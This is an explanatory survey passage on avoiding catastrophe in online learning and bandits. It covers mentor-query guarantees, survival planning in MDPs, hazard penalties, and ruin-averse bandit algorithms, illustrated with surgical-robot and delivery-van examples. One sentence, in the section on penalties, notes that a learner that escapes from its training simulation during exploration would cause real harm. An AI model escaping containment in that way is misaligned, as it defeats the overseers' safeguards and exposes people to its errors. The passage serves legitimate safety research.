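| 2 | 2 million | 0.0017 | 346,000 | 17% |
| 5 | 16 million | 0.00033 | 2.2 million | 14% |
| 10 | 512 million | 0.00009 | 24 million | 4.6% |
| 20 | 524 billion | 0.00002 | 1.5 billion | 0.3% |

With a perfectly safe surgeon, the robot survives forever with probability at least 0.99, and the share of rounds in which it needs help tends to zero. But the allowances mustn't shrink too quickly. If the robot halved its allowance every period, the limit on queries would stay at 14% of rounds.

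A risk budget may be more useful than subconstant regret for a hospital that doesn't know how long it will use a robot, because it gives one learner a limit that holds at every moment, while subconstant regret requires different settings for each horizon. But someone has to decide how large the limit is, and it can't be zero unless the robot can avoid mistakes altogether.

### What the guarantee requires

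Plaut and colleagues list serious obstacles to practical use in their papers, although they describe their conditions as "mild" in a plain-language summary. The learner must perfectly measure how far an input is from earlier ones. It doesn't need to know the encoding behind these distances, but Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

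A small failure rate in the detector can undo the guarantee. Suppose the majority-vote robot's 90 mistakes would all be on unfamiliar inputs where the wrong action is fatal. A perfect detector flags all 90 inputs, so the robot asks the surgeon each time and survives. If the detector has a 1% chance of missing each input, independently of the others, the robot survives all 90 with probability $0.99^{90}$, or about 0.40.

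The covers also require a lot of computation. With a VC dimension of 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a cover needs at most about $10^{28}$ policies, and the algorithm has to keep a weight for each. Plaut and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods that avoid writing out the cover. They also assume that the learner observes everything relevant about its situation and knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's.

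The heavy dependence on dimension arises because the learner has to cover the input space with queries. Plaut and colleagues think that examples collected before the run could remove much of the need for this.

Finally, the mentor has to be almost always safe, because the bounds limit only how much worse the learner does than its mentor.

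## Pursuing reward while keeping survival likely

A surgical robot that never cuts never kills anyone with a cut. If its only aim is to maximize the survival product, and stopping is perfectly safe, then stopping in every round is an optimal policy, even though the patient still has the tumour that the robot was supposed to remove. A delivery van that never leaves the garage has the same perfect record. (Doing nothing isn't always safe, of course. A car that stops in the fast lane may kill someone.)

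A useful system also has to earn some reward. Several methods combine reward with survival, and they differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the risks beforehand.

### Planning with known risks

If the designer knows the transition probabilities of an MDP, no learning is necessary. A computer can find the safest policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the run. Let $V_n(s)$ be the greatest possible chance of surviving $n$ more steps from state $s$. Every living state has $V_0(s) = 1$, and for longer runs

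$$V_n(s) = \max_a \sum_{s' \text{ alive}} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s').$$

Abate, Prandini and colleagues developed this approach in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008). "Hybrid" systems combine continuous quantities with discrete modes, as in their case study on regulating temperature. The "alive" states can be any region the designer wants the system to stay in.

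Suppose the robot's patient is stable, bleeding or dead. A stable patient stays stable if the robot waits. If the patient is bleeding, the robot can clamp the vessel or repair it. Clamping carries a 2% chance of death per step and otherwise leaves the patient bleeding. Repairing carries a 5% chance of death and otherwise makes the patient stable.

| Steps left | Survival if it clamps now | Survival if it repairs now | Safest action |
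|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.95 | clamp |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.95 | clamp |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.95 | repair |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.95 | repair |

Each row uses the one above it. With four steps left, for example, clamping leaves the patient bleeding with three steps left. The best chance of survival from there is 0.95, so the overall chance is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The safest action depends on both the state and the time remaining.

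Under the recursion, the best choice for a stable patient is to wait until the end, which gives a survival probability of 1. We therefore need a reward to make the robot do any work. Suppose the robot can also operate on a stable patient, which removes part of the tumour, earns a reward of 1 and causes bleeding with probability 0.1.

The designer might now ask for the highest expected reward among policies that keep survival above some floor, such as 0.99. A standard way to solve this is to put a price $\lambda$ on survival. The robot receives a bonus of $\lambda$ if the patient is alive at the end, and the same backward recursion maximizes the expected reward plus the bonus. The designer then adjusts $\lambda$ until survival is high enough. For a run of four steps that starts with a stable patient, the results are:

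| Price of survival | When the robot operates on a stable patient | Survival | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 197 | all four steps | 0.9896 | 3.62 |
| 197 to 215 | last three steps | 0.9942 | 2.71 |
| 215 to 450 | last two steps | 0.9980 | 1.90 |
| above 450 | last step only | 1 | 1 |

The robot operates in the last step no matter how much weight survival is given, because a patient who is bleeding at the end still counts as alive. The designer can correct this flaw in the example's final scoring by giving a bleeding patient a final value below 1.

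No size of penalty for catastrophe gives a survival probability of exactly 0.99. The highest expected reward with a survival probability of at least 0.99 is 3.55. To achieve it, the robot operates from the first step on a randomly chosen 92% of patients and waits one step before operating on the other 8%.

Unlike this lottery, some lotteries are harmful. Suppose a hospital offers a single operation that patients survive with probability 0.9, and the average survival probability must be at least 0.95. The hospital can meet this floor by operating on a randomly chosen half of its patients and sending the rest home, but those who have the operation still have only a 0.9 chance of surviving it. A designer who objects to this has to apply the floor to each patient's chance of survival after the lottery.

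The method also requires transition probabilities that nobody knows for a new robot, and the number of states can be enormous. If six measurements describe a patient and each can take 100 values, there are $10^{12}$ states to evaluate at every step.

### Limits on the total hazard

Many methods replace the survival floor with a limit on a sum, because sums are easier to optimize. The earlier bound $S \ge 1 - H$ justifies this replacement. It is a case of Boole's inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

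A survival floor of $1 - \delta$ thus becomes a limit of $\delta$ on the total hazard. For a floor of 0.99, this limit is barely stricter than the floor itself, but for a floor of 0.5, it rules out many policies that meet the floor.

As noted earlier, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can be much too cautious if the run continues after one. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Then

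$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. If a car that drifts out of its lane stays out for 20 steps on average, then limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 limits the chance of ever drifting out to 0.0005. For a designer willing to accept a 0.01 chance, this limit is twenty times too strict, and the car may drive more slowly than it needs to. Counting only the first unsafe step of each run fixes this, but the car then has to record whether it has already left the lane.

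### Penalties and the cost of learning from them

Instead of setting a limit, the designer can subtract a penalty $c$ per unit of hazard, so that an action with reward $r$ and hazard $h$ has value $r - ch$. If doing nothing has value 0, the learner acts whenever $r > ch$.

A large penalty for a catastrophe may still be far too small to keep survival likely. Suppose a van earns 1 for each delivery trip and crashes with probability 0.0005 per trip, and the designer values a crash at −1,000. Each trip has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the van always drives, and it survives 10,000 trips with probability 0.007. The calculation treats each trip separately, so it doesn't account for the risk the van has already taken.

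If rewards are at most 1, a penalty of $T/\delta$ is large enough. The van then accepts only trips with a hazard below $\delta/T$, so the total hazard stays below $\delta$. For 10,000 trips and a survival probability of 0.99, this penalty is one million. The right penalty grows with the horizon, and it also prevents the van from making ten slightly riskier trips and then stopping, although those trips would hardly affect its survival.

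A large penalty also makes learning slow. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, examines this for a learner choosing among several policies. The learner first explores, and during this phase it may pick catastrophic actions because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate them. It then commits to one policy. Its payoff is the reward minus $1/\tau$ times the risk of catastrophe, where $\tau$, the risk tolerance, is a very small number.

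Payoffs can then be as low as about $-1/\tau$. The standard bounds on how many samples a learner needs to estimate an average grow with the square of the payoff range, so a penalty of a million multiplies the bound by about $10^{12}$. The underlying difficulty is that a rare danger may not appear for a very long time. If a fault shows up in one operation in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

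The post's remedy is to test the policies on inputs where catastrophes are likely. The learner needs a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy. This guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning it gives every truly dangerous input at least $1/a$ of its correct weight, for some known constant $a$. If $a$ is 100, at least one test in 100 triggers the fault on average, and about 300 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. The learner also caps the penalty. This does no harm because the post assumes some policy has no risk, so once a penalty is large enough to rule out a dangerous policy, a larger one makes no difference. The number of samples then depends on $a$ instead of $1/\tau$.

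According to the post, these conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to guess where the dangers lie for every policy under consideration, and a danger that nobody imagined gets no weight. The method also fails if the AI system can escape from the simulation during exploration, since its errors would then have real consequences.

### Running out of money

In all these models, a single bad round can be fatal. Other failures build up from many small losses, as when an investor goes bankrupt after a series of bad trades or a medical trial stops because too many patients have got worse. The learner sees these losses as they happen, so it has some warning.

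In the 2019 conference paper *Open Problem*, Perotto and co-authors asked how a bandit algorithm should behave under such a threat. In the simplest version, the learner starts with a budget $B$. Arm $i$ gives a reward of +1 with probability $p_i$ and −1 otherwise, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero.

For a single arm this is the old problem of the gambler's ruin. Let $x$ be the chance of ever being one unit poorer than now. Either the next pull loses, or it wins and the gambler later loses two units, so

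$$x = (1-p) + p\,x^2.$$

If $p > 1/2$, the relevant solution is $x = (1-p)/p$. Ruin requires losing one unit $B$ times over, so the gambler survives forever with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^B.$$

If $p \le 1/2$, ruin is certain in the long run.

Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, tested standard algorithms on ten arms whose probabilities of winning were evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.55. Each run had a budget of 10 and lasted up to 5,000 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 2,000 times.

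| Method | Share of runs that survived |
|---|---|
| Always the best arm | 0.86 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.37 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.36 |
| Best average so far | 0.35 |
| UCB1 | 0.25 |
| A random arm each round | 0.12 |

UCB1 did so badly because it explores heavily at the start, when the budget is smallest. Picking one arm at random and keeping it guarantees a fixed share of the best policy's survival probability. The formula above and Perotto and colleagues' single-arm figures imply that this rule would have survived about 31% of the time, which is better than UCB1 even though the rule involves no learning.

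Perotto and colleagues conclude that naive methods such as epsilon-greedy survive more often than algorithms with optimal regret. Their figures support this only weakly, since a difference of one percentage point over 2,000 runs could be due to chance, and Thompson sampling did as well as the naive methods. The comparison with the best arm is much clearer. If epsilon-greedy's surviving runs had earned as much as the best arm's, ruin alone would still have left its earnings 57% below the best arm's. Its full shortfall was 70%, and UCB1's was 91%.

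### Splitting the budget

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave the first theoretical answer to the open problem. They score a policy by its expected total reward up to ruin or the end of the run, whichever comes first. They prove that for any policy, there is a problem where some other policy earns more by an amount proportional to $T$.

An example with a budget of 1 shows why. One arm wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. A player who always chooses the better arm survives forever with probability 0.89. A learner that starts with the worse arm goes bankrupt immediately half the time, so it survives with probability at most 0.49. Surviving runs earn about 0.8 per round, so this first pull lowers expected reward over $T$ rounds by about $0.32\,T$. A learner that starts with the other arm faces the same problem if we swap the arms,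 as in "Heaven or Hell".

Riou and colleagues aim for a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on some problem without doing worse on another. A policy can achieve this for the chance of ruin by dividing the budget into one purse for each arm. The learner may play an arm only while that arm's purse has money in it, and winnings go back into the same purse. They call any such policy an EXPLOIT policy.

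The learner goes bankrupt only if every purse runs out, so the chance of ruin is a product:

$$P(\text{ruin}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{arm } k \text{ alone loses its purse } B_k).$$

The order in which the learner plays the arms makes no difference. There is a proof that no policy can have a lower chance of ruin than this on some problems without having a higher chance on others.

Suppose there are two arms and a budget of 10. One arm wins with probability 0.6, and the other loses in the long run. A player who knew which arm was which would go bankrupt with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or 0.017. If the budget is split into two purses of 5, one for each arm, the probability is $(2/3)^5$, or 0.13. Pareto optimality is a lenient standard, because purses of 9 and 1 also satisfy it, and the probability of ruin is 0.67 if the good arm gets the purse of 1.

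On Perotto and colleagues' ten arms, purses of 1 each would give a survival probability of 0.43, higher than any learning method they tested. (They did test a rule that picks the arm with the highest sum of rewards, which should be an EXPLOIT policy, but report a survival rate of only 0.31. That is the rate for keeping a random arm, so their version may have counted wins and ignored losses.)

An EXPLOIT policy may give up on the best arm forever after an unlucky start. In the example with two purses of 5, the good arm's purse runs out 13% of the time. If the other arm also made money, just more slowly, the learner would survive on it but earn less in every later round, so regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

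Riou and colleagues fix this with an algorithm called EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE:

1. It runs a UCB rule on the arms whose purses still have money.
2. When the total budget first exceeds $nB^2$, it divides that whole amount into new purses, so that every arm gets another chance.
3. It does the same at $2nB^2$, $3nB^2$ and so on.

The learner explores freely only with money it has already won. If $p$ is the chance of ruin with the original purses, the new chance is at most

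$$p + \frac{p^{nB}}{1 - p^{nB}}.$$

With $p = 0.13$, $B = 10$ and $n = 10$, the extra term is about $10^{-88}$. If $n$ equals $\log T$, the algorithm is Pareto-optimal for total reward when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. Riou and colleagues conjecture that this also holds for other payoffs between −1 and 1.

When payoffs can be 0, the arm with the highest average reward may not be the safest. In the main experiment, arm A wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.4, while arm B wins with probability 0.1, loses with probability 0.05 and otherwise pays nothing. A third arm loses money on average. Arm A earns twice as much per round on average as B, but with a budget of 9, always playing A leads to ruin with probability $0.8^9$, or about 0.13, compared with $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, for always playing B. The best plan is to play B until the budget is large enough that ruin is unlikely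 under A, and then switch to A.

Over 200 simulated runs of up to 20,000 rounds, the original UCB went bankrupt in 10% of runs and a version of Thompson sampling in 30%. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE with $n = 10$ had the lowest bankruptcy rate, 4.5%, and the other EXPLOIT variants had rates between 5.5% and 8%. The theory predicts about 6.4% for all the EXPLOIT variants, and 200 runs are too few to tell 4.5% from 8%. In these simulations, the EXPLOIT variants were clearly less prone to bankruptcy than Thompson sampling, and probably less prone than UCB.

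In this model, survival and reward hardly conflict over long runs. Once the budget has grown, ruin is very unlikely, so a learner can put survival first for a while and lose only a small share of its total reward. In short runs, it may have to choose between survival and reward. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the designer set how strongly the learner should avoid ruin, and covers rewards without fixed limits.

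All of this depends on losses being small compared with the budget. A surgical robot gets no small warnings before it cuts an artery. In the model, it has a budget of 1, which cannot be split into purses.

### How avoiding catastrophe can lead to reward

A learner that doesn't know the risks needs outside help when a single error can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that, in MDPs, the same mentor algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This may seem to contradict the example of the robot that never cuts, which avoids catastrophe but earns nothing.

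This is because the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, not just for one kind of catastrophe, and a payoff can be the probability of any event. If the payoff is the chance that a cut does no fatal harm, a robot that always stops does at least as well as the surgeon. But if the payoff is the chance that the tumour is smaller after this step, the same robot does far worse than the surgeon. A robot that meets the guarantee for both payoffs has to operate roughly when the surgeon would.

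To turn this into a result about reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret in two. Let $s_t$ be the learner's state in round $t$ and $a_t$ its action, let $s_t^m$ be the state the mentor would have reached alone from the same start, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. In each round, the difference between the mentor's reward and the learner's is

$$\underbrace{r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

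The state-based part measures how much worse the learner's situation is than the mentor's, assuming the mentor took over in both. The action-based part measures how much worse the learner's action is than what the mentor would do in the learner's situation. If the robot caused bleeding ten minutes ago and has since done exactly what the surgeon would do with a bleeding patient, all of its current regret is state-based.

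Suppose the algorithm's additive regret in the catastrophe model is at most $R$ for every permitted payoff function. If similar situations have similar rewards, the reward $r$ is a permitted payoff function, so the action-based regret over the whole run is at most $R$.

For the state-based part, let $\Delta_t$ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the chance that the mentor is in the set in round $t$ and the chance that the learner is. The proof has three steps:

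1. Both start from the same distribution of states, so $\Delta_1 = 0$.
2. If the learner took the mentor's action in round $t$, the difference couldn't grow, because the same random process would act on both. It can grow only by as much as the learner's own action changes the chance of landing in some set $X_t$.
3. That change is the learner's shortfall for a particular payoff function, the probability that the next state lies in $X_t$. The shortfalls over all rounds add up to at most $R$, so $\Delta_t \le R$ in every round.

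Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner's worse situation costs it at most $R$ in expected reward per round, or $TR$ over the run. Adding the action-based part gives Theorem 8:

$$\text{MDP regret} \le (T+1)\,R.$$

"Heaven or Hell" shows that the factor of $T$ is unavoidable. If a learner goes to Hell with probability 0.001, its regret in the catastrophe model is only 0.001, for the one round in which it made the choice. But a learner in Hell misses Heaven's reward in every later round, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 10.

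This is why the total regret $R$ in the catastrophe model, which is the sum of the learner's shortfalls, has to tend to zero. If $R$ is a constant 0.01, the bound on MDP regret is about $0.01\,T$, which is linear in $T$. If $R$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as in a standard regret bound, the bound on MDP regret grows like $T^{1.5}$, which is vacuous because regret can't exceed $T$. If $R$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$, the bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, so the regret per round tends to zero. The proof uses only the additive form of the guarantee, not the product.

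Theorem 9 drops the assumption that similar situations have similar rewards. The action-based regret is zero in any round where the learner takes the mentor's action and at most 1 in any other round, so its total is at most the number of mistakes. These mistakes add little to the regret bound. For one-dimensional states and a million rounds, they contribute about 32, while the state-based part contributes about 31,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

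Theorem 10 combines these results. With states described by $n$ numbers, the MDP regret is of the same order as the number of queries,

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and constants. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko had obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012, for MDPs in which the learner can recover from every error. Irreversible errors therefore don't make the rate any worse, provided that a mentor is available. But the rate is slow in both cases. In ten dimensions, a million rounds give a bound of about 0.53 per round, when the largest possible regret is 1.

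The theorem also needs a stronger form of local generalization. In the catastrophe model, copying the mentor's action from a similar situation only has to be about as safe as what the mentor would do in the current one. Here it also has to lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left if the car is slightly left of centre and on the right otherwise. Near the centre both choices may be perfectly safe, but they put the car on opposite sides of the obstacle, so the assumption fails for any value of its constant $L$. The proof needs the stronger assumption because it shows that the learner's states resemble the mentor's, not only that they are equally good.

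Finally, the learner aims only to match its mentor. If the surgeon never operates, a robot that never operates has no regret, so the original objection still applies. The robot can't tell that it is missing out on reward, because it never observes its reward. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 alternative by Vanessa Kosoy in which the learner can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. To get this result, Kosoy also assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works.
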